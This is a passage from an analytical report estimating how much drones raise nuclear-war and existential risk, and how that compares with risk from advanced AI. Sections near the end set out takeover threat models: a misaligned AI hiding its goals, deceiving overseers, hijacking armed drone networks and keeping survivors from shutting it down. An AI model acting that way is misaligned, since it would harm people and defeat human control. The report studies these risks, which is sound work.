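| 110 experts, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill over ten million by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
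| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

The experts' yearly estimates mostly fall as the event gets worse, but the superforecasters' do not. The 2022 group of superforecasters gave a slightly higher yearly chance to a war that kills a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, than the 2024 group gave to one that kills more than ten million. Any war that kills a tenth of humanity also kills more than ten million people, so it cannot be more likely. Small differences between such estimates therefore should not be given much weight.

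It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters have proved themselves mainly on questions that were settled within six months, but this one covers two decades. The experts know more about nuclear weapons, but people who already worry about nuclear war may be more likely to become experts on it. Very few of the experts came from East Asia, eastern Europe or the Middle East.

Newer work has not replaced these figures. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* repeats the same 5% and 1% and is not a second survey. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) is a pilot study of how far forecasters and experts agree. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026) reports on a United Nations survey, published in September 2026, in which 76% of about 1,300 respondents expected a large-scale war to affect much of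 humanity within seven years. But the survey measured perceptions, and a large-scale war need not be nuclear.

### Soldiers saved against a nuclear war risked

Machines that replace soldiers should save soldiers' lives. In a 2020 article, Aguirre weighs that benefit against a higher chance of nuclear war.

Take a war in which n soldiers would die, and which has a probability p of leading to a nuclear war that kills N people. The expected number of deaths is n + pN. If autonomous weapons replace the soldiers but raise the probability of nuclear war by δ, it becomes (p + δ)N. The exchange costs lives on balance when

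δN > n.

Aguirre estimates that a nuclear war would kill one to seven billion people and that autonomous weapons would save tens of thousands of lives at most. With 50,000 lives saved and one billion people killed, the weapons do more harm than good if they raise the chance of nuclear war by more than one in 20,000. Nobody could detect a change that small, even afterwards.

A critic who replied to the article thought this undercounted the lives that automation could save. About 87,000 people a year were then dying in wars involving states. If automation prevented a quarter of those deaths, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. That raises the break-even point to about one in 1,500.

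The critic's number matters because Aguirre's own range is so wide. Aguirre puts the chance of a nuclear war between great powers over the next few decades at about 0.5% to 20%, and supposes that autonomous weapons raise it by a tenth. At the top of the range, with N at seven billion, the expected toll is about 140 million lives. At the bottom, with N at one billion, it is 500,000, which is fewer than the critic's 650,000. Aguirre's conclusion holds across most of the range, but it depends on the inputs more than Aguirre admits. N also has to be in the billions for the expected toll to exceed the critic's savings by so much. If a limited nuclear war killed 50 million people, δ would have to be above 1.3% to outweigh those savings.

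The calculation shows why a tiny effect on nuclear risk could matter more than a large effect on ordinary battles. But it is based on the assumption that δ is positive. Governments have often held back after losing a drone when they would have retaliated for the loss of a crew, so some drones may lower the chance of war. Those drones would save lives both in ordinary battles and by reducing nuclear risk. Determining whether δ is positive or negative requires other evidence.

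### An estimate for each route

Founders Pledge calls autonomous weapons a threat multiplier, but its summary gives no figure. In the research note for Rethink Priorities, Guest estimated that narrow AI, meaning AI built for limited tasks, makes nuclear war over the next 30 years about 30% more likely. Guest attributed 45% of that increase to threatened second strikes, 30% to handing launch decisions to machines, 20% to worse information for leaders and 5% to autonomous weapons.

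If we assume a 10% baseline chance of nuclear war over 30 years, drones would raise it to 13%. Of the three added percentage points, 1.35 come from threats to second strikes, 0.9 from delegated launch, 0.6 from worse information and 0.15 from autonomous weapons.

The 10% baseline falls within the range of the survey estimates. Extended over 30 years, the yearly figures in the survey table give 1.5% for the 2024 superforecasters, about 7% for the 2024 experts and 18.5% for the 1997 experts, who were asked about any use of nuclear weapons in combat. The next table shows how the result changes with the baseline or Guest's 30%. Its last three columns are in percentage points over 30 years.

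| Baseline | Increase due to narrow AI | Total added | From threatened second strikes | From autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 30% | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 30% | 3.0 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 60% | 6.0 | 2.70 | 0.30 |
| 18.5% | 30% | 5.6 | 2.50 | 0.28 |

Adding Guest's 30% to a survey estimate would probably count AI's effect twice. The 30% is an increase over the risk in a world where AI has no effect on nuclear war, whereas experts who put the risk at 5% or 10% have presumably allowed for AI already. If the risk is 10% with AI included, it is 10%/1.3, or about 7.7%, without it, and AI accounts for about 2.3 percentage points rather than three.

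Guest's figures, like Aguirre's, are personal judgements. Guest says they are not based on a formal model and might change a good deal with more rigorous research. They are based mostly on reading done in early 2022, before any of the drone attacks on Russia's bombers and radars. Guest also assumes that nobody builds transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution), which seemed a safer assumption in 2022 than it does now.

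Guest's categories also don't match drones very well. Guest gives 1.35 points to threats to second strikes, which include cyberattacks as well as drones, and does not divide the points between the two. Nuclear-armed drones such as Poseidon come under delegated launch. Because the estimate is about AI, it barely counts remotely piloted drones, which did most of the damage in Operation Spider's Web. The smallest item, at 0.15 points, covers both accidents with autonomous weapons and the temptation for a country that has fallen behind in conventional forces to turn to nuclear ones.

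Even that smallest item matters in Aguirre's terms. An added risk of 0.15 percentage points, or one in 667, is 30 times the break-even point for 50,000 soldiers saved and a little more than twice the critic's break-even point. If a nuclear war killed a billion people, the added risk would mean 1.5 million expected deaths over 30 years.

### Checking Guest against the survey

Williams and colleagues did not ask about drones, but some of their survey questions were closely related. Guest attributed 45% of the increase, the largest share, to threatened second strikes. In the survey, the median participant's forecast did not change when told that missile submarines would become easier to detect by 2030. Many individuals did change their forecasts, but they disagreed about the direction. This fits the physical evidence that drones are unlikely to find submarines at sea, though the question asked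 participants to assume that detection would become easier. The survey result suggests that 45% is too high, at least for submarines, but it may not apply to mobile missiles.

The survey gives more support to Guest's worry about launch decisions. Participants considered an agreement among the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to assess AI in nuclear command systems and keep high-risk models out of them. The median expert thought it would cut the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster thought 7%. These estimates imply that AI in nuclear command would make a catastrophe at least 25% more likely by the experts' figure and at least 8% by the superforecasters'. Guest's shares for delegated launch and worse information add up to a 15% increase, which is between the two.

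For wars that drones might start or widen, the survey allows a rough calculation. The median expert saw a 10% chance that by 2030 fighting between Russia and a NATO member other than the United States would kill more than 500 people in a year, and thought that such a conflict would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. Tripling a 5% risk gives 15%. For the overall figure to be 5%, the risk without the conflict must be about 3.9%. Now let drones raise the chance of the conflict by a fifth, from 10% to 12%. The overall risk becomes

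0.12 × 15% + 0.88 × 3.9% ≈ 5.2%.

That is an increase of about 4% on the original risk, roughly three times what Guest allowed for autonomous weapons in all the world's rivalries combined. A rise in the chance of conflict from 10% to 10.7% would match Guest's figure. The figure of a fifth is invented, and the conflict would not cause all of the tripling, because relations would already be bad if the two sides were fighting. But after the drone incursion into Poland in September 2025, a rise of less than one percentage point does not seem far-fetched. Guest probably gave this route too little weight and the first route too much.

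These corrections partly cancel out. If drones account for half of Guest's first item, a quarter of delegated launch and all of the last item, they make nuclear war about 10% more likely. With the 10% baseline, that adds one percentage point over 30 years. The increase is about 0.2 points with the lowest baseline in the table and about two points with the highest. The shares attributed to drones are guesses. Someone who expects drones to hunt down mobile missiles could reasonably triple the estimate, and someone who expects them to make leaders more cautious could reasonably divide it by ten.

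### How many people would die?

The toll depends mostly on which countries fight. Survey participants divided the risk fairly evenly among five rivalries: Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the two Koreas, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. A drone-related war is at least as likely to be regional as global, since India and Pakistan have already fought each other with drones.

Explosions, burns and radiation would kill people within hours or weeks. In the worst estimates, most deaths come later, from hunger. If the fires in burning cities are intense enough, they carry soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. There the soot absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which lifts the soot higher, and it may stay up for years. The ground below becomes colder, darker and drier, and crops fail even in countries that took no part in the war. Scientists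 in the 1980s named this nuclear winter.

The best-known recent figures come from Xia and colleagues (2022), who combined climate, crop and fishery models for wars of different sizes. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites these figures in a review of what could wipe out humanity. The table shows three of these wars.

| War | Weapons on cities and industry | Soot in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
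|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, smallest case | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan, largest case | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies against Russia, with China also attacked | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Fifteen kilotons is about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. In the smallest case, the world's main crops yield 7% fewer calories over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. In the largest, they yield about 90% fewer three to four years after the war. Cold does the most harm far from the equator, so even after a war between India and Pakistan, it would harm Russia, China, the United States and Europe more than either of those two countries.

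The famine figures assume that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain that would have gone to livestock. Under these assumptions, famine after the largest India–Pakistan war would kill 2.5 billion people. If people instead ate all of the animals' grain, wasted no food at home and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone. Nobody expects such equal sharing after a nuclear war, but the difference shows that much of the predicted famine depends on how governments distribute food, which climate models cannot forecast.

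### Why scientists disagree about nuclear winter

Some scientists think that far less soot would reach the stratosphere. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins contrast Xia's figures with the work of Reisner and colleagues, who predicted that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder effects. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. Ross sides with the first group and argues that the laboratories have an interest in a world where striking first is still an option. The critics have also accused the other side of political motives ever since Edward Teller called Carl Sagan a propagandist in the 1980s, but neither accusation settles how high the smoke would rise.

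Large wildfires provide some real-world evidence for the nuclear winter models. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 reached the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and lifted it further, as the models predict. But those fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot. Even the smallest India–Pakistan case involves 250 times as much, and that soot would come from cities, which may burn quite differently from forests because of their concrete, rubble and modern building materials.

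The US Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the dispute. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), did not take a side. Ross reports that the studies they reviewed largely agreed that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but disagreed about whether a nuclear war would put that much soot there. The National Academies ran no models of their own, did not estimate deaths and left out radioactive fallout.

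It did propose more realistic wars for others to model. The largest involves 2,000 warheads, compared with 4,400 in Xia's, and the regional one 150, compared with as many as 500, which is more than India and Pakistan are thought to own. It also judged that a country at war would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. By this reasoning, the largest figures in the table describe wars at the extreme end of what could happen. Halving the number of warheads would not necessarily halve the famine, though, because commanders would probably keep the most important targets, many of which are in or near big cities.

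The committee's main point was that uncertainty grows with every step from the explosion to the harvest. If estimates of the soot produced, the share that reaches the stratosphere and the loss of crops could each be off by a factor of two in either direction, the combined estimate could be off by a factor of eight. A United Nations scientific panel is due to report on the same questions in 2027.

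A regional nuclear war could plausibly kill tens of millions of people directly, and its effect on food could range from a severe rise in prices to a famine that kills hundreds of millions. An all-out war between Russia and the United States would kill hundreds of millions directly. There is a serious possibility that famine would kill billions, even if smoke blocked little sunlight, because the war would also wreck the ports, fuel supplies and fertiliser plants on which food depends.

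### Could it be an existential catastrophe?

An existential catastrophe would have to kill everyone or leave the survivors permanently unable to rebuild. Five billion deaths would be by far the worst disaster in history, but they would not meet the first condition. Xia's worst case starts with a world population of 6.7 billion, and roughly a billion people survive the bombs and the famine, about as many as were alive in 1800. Many of them would be in the southern hemisphere. In the model, Australia still grows enough wheat to feed itself and New Zealand does better than most countries, although refugees might change that.

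ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins conclude that nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction directly. People live in so many places that a disaster would have to reach nearly all of them to kill everyone, and the soot from a nuclear war would clear in about a decade. They are more concerned about a second disaster, such as a pandemic or another war, which a world that had lost its governments, laboratories and hospitals would be much less able to stop.

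Permanent collapse is harder to rule out than extinction, because it depends on what survivors would do over centuries. Historical comparisons are loose. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that diseases from Europe killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. Their descendants still live there, but the Aztec and Inca empires fell and outsiders took most of the land. After a global nuclear war, there would be no outsiders to take over or to help. Survivors would have advantages that earlier peoples lacked, including libraries, scrap metal and the knowledge that electricity and vaccines are possible, but the most accessible coal and oil would already be gone.

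Preparation could improve the odds of survival. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines whether people could live on a balanced diet of foods that need little sunlight or warmth after 150 million tonnes of soot entered the atmosphere. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production* calculates how New Zealand might feed itself on hardy crops without any trade. Such plans need working factories and farm machinery, so they are most useful in countries that were not attacked.

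These considerations make recovery likely, though nobody has a reliable figure for how likely. To see the scale of drones' contribution, take the one percentage point that they might add to the chance of nuclear war over 30 years. The experts of 2022 thought a war that kills a tenth of humanity about a sixth as likely per year as the experts of 1997 thought any nuclear use in combat, so assume that one nuclear war in six grows that large. If one in twenty of those ended in permanent collapse, drones would add

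0.01 × 1/6 × 1/20,

or about one in 12,000, to the chance of an existential catastrophe over those 30 years. The one in twenty is invented, and the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower. By the same reckoning, drones would be about 20 times as likely to cause a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people and still left a civilisation able to recover.

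## Is this danger larger or smaller than the danger from advanced AI?

Advanced AI means general-purpose systems that match or exceed human experts across many fields, and their successors. It could cause a catastrophe in two main ways. People could misuse it, for example to design a disease, or a system could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend, and escape their control.

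Most published comparisons are between advanced AI and nuclear war as a whole. Drones account for only a small part of the nuclear risk, because most of it would exist without them. If drones make nuclear war about 10% more likely, their share of the total risk is about 9% (10/110).

### The published estimates side by side

The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known comparison in *The Precipice* (2020). He personally judged the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years to be about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI.

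The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced some of the nuclear forecasts in the previous section, also covered AI. Participants forecast the chance of a catastrophe, defined as more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years, and of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The AI figures in the table come from Hadshar, and the nuclear ones come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. Drones' share is one eleventh of the nuclear figure.

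| Who, and when | Event | Nuclear weapons | Drones' share | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 0.1% | 0.009% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 4% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Experts, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 8% | 0.7% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.007% | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.55% | 0.05% | 3% |

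In every row, the risk from advanced AI is larger than drones' share of nuclear risk. The gap is smallest in the superforecasters' estimate for catastrophe, where the AI risk is about six times as large, and largest in Ord's estimate, where it is about 1,100 times as large. Drones would have to account for more than half of all nuclear risk to reverse even the smallest gap.

It is much less clear whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons as a whole. Nuclear specialists estimated nuclear risk and AI specialists estimated AI risk, and each group may overrate the danger it studies. The superforecasters, who estimated both, thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

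The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its AI forecasts are old. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer ones, from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

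With rapid progress, the median for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%. Subtracting the AI median leaves about five percentage points for everything else, though subtracting medians gives only a rough guide. Even if nuclear war accounted for all five points, drones' share would be less than half a point, which is under a quarter of the AI risk with slow progress.

Another recent survey, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, reports urgent concern among 111 national security specialists about both catastrophic AI risk and AI in nuclear systems. Their concern does not show which danger is more likely.

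### How far the numbers can be trusted

Nobody has a track record of forecasting such events decades ahead. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 shorter-term tournament questions that had an answer by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Their accuracy so far is therefore no reason to prefer either group's long-term forecasts.

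The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates. Members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, according to a discussion below Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The effect would be smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, but nobody in the discussion could tell how much smaller. The choice of experts may matter too. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

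Participants may disagree less about how the two dangers compare than about the size of either one. Those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement probably reflects how pessimistic people are in general. But general pessimism cannot explain all of it, because experts and superforecasters differed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

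The disagreement about AI is wider still among people chosen for their opposing views. In a separate Forecasting Research Institute project, experts worried about AI debated sceptics. The worried group put the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Debate did little to narrow the gap, and events before 2030 may not narrow it much either. Learning the answer to one of the most informative questions the researchers found would be expected to close only about 5% of it.

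The existential risk from drones is about one in 12,000 over 30 years, according to the rough calculation in the previous section. Extended to the end of the century, that is about 0.02%, a sixth of the sceptics' figure for AI. Since the drone estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, someone who agrees with the sceptics could reasonably think the two dangers are similar. Someone who agrees with the worried group would think AI is about 1,000 times more dangerous.

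### Why catastrophe and extinction give different rankings

Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe roughly shows how often forecasters expect a catastrophe to end in extinction. For nuclear weapons, the result is about one in 54 for the superforecasters and one in 15 for the experts. For AI, it is about one in six for the superforecasters and one in four for the experts.

Forecasters had clear reasons to think people would survive a nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that many pointed to the southern hemisphere, the Arctic tundra and isolated Pacific islands, which nobody would be likely to bomb. The soot would also clear in time, and survivors would not face an adversary still trying to harm them after the warheads had exploded.

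A misaligned AI system might keep acting after the first disaster, and it could prevent survivors from regaining control because they might shut it down. That makes recovery less likely, but it does not make extinction certain. Some tournament teams argued that an AI would have little reason to kill people in remote places, because doing so would take a lot of resources, and that people would defend themselves.

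AI could also cause an existential catastrophe without killing anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive and may even prosper but can never regain control of their future. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe covers all three, but the tournament's extinction question did not. This may partly explain why Ord's 10% for AI is higher than the experts' 3%.

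The ranking therefore depends partly on what someone values. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if humanity could eventually recover and existential if it could not. Someone concerned mainly with people alive today may care most about the chance of a catastrophe, which nuclear weapons and AI are about as likely to cause. Someone who gives great weight to future generations will care more about extinction and permanent collapse, which AI is much more likely to cause.

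### How the two dangers work

The final step in a nuclear war is the best understood, because nine states already have warheads and physicists know what one would do to a city. The main uncertainty about drones is how often they would lead a government to use a nuclear weapon.

With AI the final step is uncertain as well. Tournament teams suggested that an AI might use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains or technology that does not exist yet. Arguments for the danger therefore tend to consist of several steps, each with its own probability. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate, which Hadshar cites, is an example:

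- People will be able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically by 2070 (65%).
- They will have strong incentives to do so (80%).
- Safe systems will be much harder to build than ones that seek power but still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some systems will then seek power in ways that do great harm, such as more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).

Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 14%. If each were 20 percentage points lower, the result would be 2.4%. Small disagreements about each step can therefore produce a large disagreement about the result, as they can in the estimates for drones.

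The evidence also differs in kind. For nuclear war there are 81 years of history, including several near misses and one war in which a country used the weapons. For drones there are about six episodes in which someone used them against a nuclear-armed state. No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so the evidence on AI comes from experiments, small incidents and reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest. Evidence that an AI deceives its testers does not show that it could defeat an army. The same caution applies to drones, since a successful raid on bombers does not show that a nuclear launch would follow.

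A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people within a day. An AI catastrophe could be just as sudden, or it could take decades. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a gradual version in which each AI system does what its users want, but competition leads people to hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer take back control.

The warning signs of the two dangers also differ. A nuclear crisis usually comes with threats and troop movements, although a false alarm may leave only minutes to react. AI may cause smaller disasters first. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Some respondents expected such events to make governments act before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

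But a warning helps only if people draw the right lesson from it. After Ukraine's attacks on Russian bombers, some analysts feared that other attackers would conclude it was safe to strike nuclear forces. Companies and governments could make a similar mistake after an AI accident that did little harm. A misaligned system that hid its goals might give no warning at all.

### The strongest case for each ranking

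The best reason to put nuclear war ahead of advanced AI is that it could happen tonight, without any new technology. The weapons are ready, one nuclear-armed state is fighting a large war in Europe, and leaders have come close to using nuclear weapons before.

This argument is strongest for the next few years. In 2022 the superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and AI a 0.01% chance. By those figures, drones' share of the nuclear risk alone, about 0.045%, was more than four times the AI risk.

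The newer survey gives less support to that view in the short term. It puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. In 2022, nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 at 1%. That scales to about 0.55% for the four and a half years that remained in mid-2026, of which drones account for 0.05 percentage points. Until 2030, drones are therefore more than half as dangerous as AI if AI progresses slowly, but only about a twentieth as dangerous if it progresses rapidly.

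The best reason to consider AI the larger danger is that the danger from it could grow very quickly. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written by three researchers connected with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory in the United States, gives an example of how much faster than expected AI can progress. Between 1994 and 2016, scientists' accuracy in predicting the structure of the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. In 2020, the AI system AlphaFold reached an accuracy that scientists, at that pace, would have reached in the 2070s.

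Generous and colleagues also cite research showing that large models can already deceive their overseers and hide their true objectives, which would make a growing danger harder to notice.

Forecasters' estimates depend heavily on how capable they expect AI to become. In a follow-up to the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% if AI could do any human job cheaply by 2070. Without that assumption, they put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.225%. AI experts gave 6% with the assumption and 2% without it.

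Both groups said they would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing these risks. But when superforecasters divided $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was spending anything on them, they gave nuclear risk the most. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters considered AI underfunded rather than more dangerous.

The case that AI is the larger danger is stronger over several decades, because AI is changing faster than nuclear arsenals, but over the next few years the case for nuclear weapons is stronger. Even someone who considers nuclear weapons more dangerous than AI need not rank drones above AI, since drones account for only a small part of the nuclear danger.

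### How a race for AI could lead to nuclear war

The two dangers are connected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race to build artificial general intelligence, AI at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task, would make nuclear war more likely. If governments believe the winner could dominate everyone else, those that are behind have a reason to attack before the race ends.

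Supporters of racing often picture it as a prisoner's dilemma. A country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Each country scores higher by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and score 2 instead of 3.

That picture leaves out the danger that a race creates for everyone. Suppose each country that races adds a risk, of war or of losing control of the AI, that lowers both countries' scores by r points. Racing alone then scores 4 − r and mutual restraint scores 3, so racing alone is better only if r is less than 1. If the rival is already racing, joining in scores 2 − 2r and staying out scores −r, so joining is better only if r is less than 2. When r is between 1 and 2, each country does better to race only if it expects its rival to race, so mistrust alone could start a race that neither country wants.

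The next decision is whether to attack. Suppose a government believes with probability d that its rival's AI will end its independence, which would be a loss of D. An attack would stop the rival with probability s and would cost W on average, including the risk of nuclear retaliation. Attacking looks better when

s × d × D > W.

If D is 100, s is one half and W is 15, the government would have to be more than 30% sure that the rival's AI would end its independence. If drones make an attack seem cheap and easy to deny, W might fall to 5, and the threshold would drop to 10%. Data centres are much easier targets than mobile missiles because they are large, stay in one place and need a steady supply of power. The government could be badly wrong about W, as it could be in a first strike against nuclear weapons.

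A race could also make governments fear for their nuclear weapons. Generous and colleagues worry that AI could help an enemy find a way to stop the United States from retaliating, for example by locating its submarines. Trying a thousand ideas once took many expensive experts, but the group estimates that AI can generate and test a thousand new algorithms for some problems in minutes, for a few hundred dollars. New weapons take far longer to develop. The first of the US Navy's next class of missile submarines is due in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century.

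In November 2025 they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. The physical limits on searching the ocean are another reason to doubt that one will come. But a government could act on its fear of a breakthrough even if none came. That fear would be hard to disprove, because a rival's AI programme is mostly secret.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner of such a race could dominate everyone else. If leaders shared that doubt, they would have less reason to attack. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, still ranks war as the biggest threat from the misuse of very powerful AI, because it is severe and there are plausible ways it could happen.

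### Could a misaligned system use armed drones?

An AI system trying to overpower people would need a way to act in the physical world. Some writers imagine it inventing new weapons. Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, suggests that a less capable system, or one with little time, would take over existing military robots. A large force of armed drones would then lower the level of intelligence an AI needed to be dangerous, because an AI that could break into the drones' command network would not have to design a weapon.

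A rogue AI would also be hard to deter. Generous and colleagues point out that its motives would differ from a human enemy's and that it might be impossible to threaten. It might start a nuclear war on purpose by sending one country's drones against another's missile submarines.

Today's drones would be of limited use to an advanced AI that seized them. People have to charge them, arm them and carry them to the launch site, and many can make only one attack. An AI that took a thousand of them could do terrible damage once but would then need human help to replace them. Factories and supply depots that ran without people would remove that limit. The added danger from drones therefore depends less on how well each one recognises targets than on how many an armed force connects to one network and how few people it takes to run them.

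### Counting the same war twice

A nuclear war that began with an attack on a data centre would count as both a nuclear catastrophe and an AI catastrophe. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) lists weaker confidence in a second strike and more false alarms among the dangers of military AI. Adding those dangers to a separate estimate for nuclear war would count some wars twice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) argues more broadly that AI risk arises from how AI interacts with institutions and infrastructure and does not belong to any single field.

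Experts in the 2026 survey disagreed about how to classify such cases. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every kind of catastrophe that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated the main non-AI causes as large risks in their own right. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI. Part of that share may come from experts counting nuclear wars as AI catastrophes.

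An example shows how much this matters. Imagine 1,000 possible versions of the rest of the century. Nuclear weapons cause a catastrophe in 40 of them and advanced AI in 20, which is close to the superforecasters' forecasts. In five of these, both are causes, because AI led to the nuclear war. The number of futures with a catastrophe is therefore

40 + 20 − 5 = 55,

and not 60.

Now suppose four of the 40 nuclear wars would not have happened without drones. AI was also a necessary cause of one of those four, in which one country sent drones to attack another's data centres because it was losing the AI race. The table shows the effect of completely removing either danger.

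| What people remove | Futures with a catastrophe | Catastrophes prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 | 0 |
| The danger from drones | 51 | 4 |
| The danger from advanced AI | 35 | 20 |
| Both | 32 | 23 |

The two counts, 4 and 20, add up to 24, but removing both dangers prevents only 23 catastrophes, because both counts include a war that removing either danger would have prevented. That war has to be subtracted once when the counts are added together, but someone deciding whether to work on drones can fairly count it, and so can someone deciding whether to work on AI.

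The overlap does not change the ranking here. Counting the shared war under drones alone would still leave AI responsible for 19 catastrophes and drones for four. A much larger overlap would make the ranking less meaningful, because many catastrophes would need both causes and could not sensibly be assigned to one.

### Could drone swarms threaten humanity by themselves?

Drones could also be weapons of mass destruction without starting a nuclear war. Aguirre uses that term for any weapon that lets one person directly kill many people with little support. He imagines small drones that each recognise a human being and fire a single shot. If each drone costs $100, half fail and delivery doubles the price, each death would cost $400. Killing 100,000 people would then cost $40 million, which is no more than the cost of a nuclear warhead, and the drones would be far cheaper to develop.

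A critic who replied to the article thought this ignored practical problems. The cheapest small drones can fly only about 100 metres. Better ones might travel at 20 km/h, so they would need half an hour to reach people 10 km from the launch site. The first shots would raise the alarm, most people would be inside buildings or vehicles, and the drones' batteries would soon run out. Aguirre answered that the critic had assumed limited progress by attackers and costly protection for every target.

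Maas, Matteucci and Cooke reached a conclusion closer to the critic's in 2022. They defined a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions, and judged that swarms were unlikely to cause one in the near term because existing weapons of mass destruction were cheaper for the purpose. They thought AI in and around nuclear weapons had much more potential to cause one.

To threaten all of humanity, a swarm would have to be thousands of times larger than the one in Aguirre's example. Turchin rounds the world's population up to ten billion and assumes one drone per person. At $30 each, the drones alone would cost $300 billion. At 100 grams each, they would weigh a million tonnes in total. With a range of one or two kilometres, they would also need carriers to take them to every inhabited place. An engineered disease could cost thousands of times less.

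Turchin concludes that swarms could threaten humanity's survival only under four conditions:

- Human-level AI arrives well after cheap robotics does.
- Drones become extremely cheap, perhaps less than a dollar each.
- Defences lag behind.
- Great powers build huge swarms that can attack civilians.

If the four conditions were independent and each had a 30% chance of being met, the chance of all four being met would be about 0.8%. Someone would still have to order an attack on everyone, or cause one by mistake, so Turchin's estimate of about 1% for the whole chain of events looks high. The rapid progress of general-purpose AI has since made the first condition less likely.

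Turchin considers it much more likely that drones would contribute to a wider catastrophe, such as a world war with nuclear and biological weapons. A swarm large enough to kill 100,000 people in a nuclear-armed country could itself provoke nuclear retaliation.

### Would governing drones be good practice for governing AI?

Even people who think AI is the larger danger might have a reason to work on drones. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, Aguirre calls governing these weapons a "dry-run, and precedent" for governing AGI.

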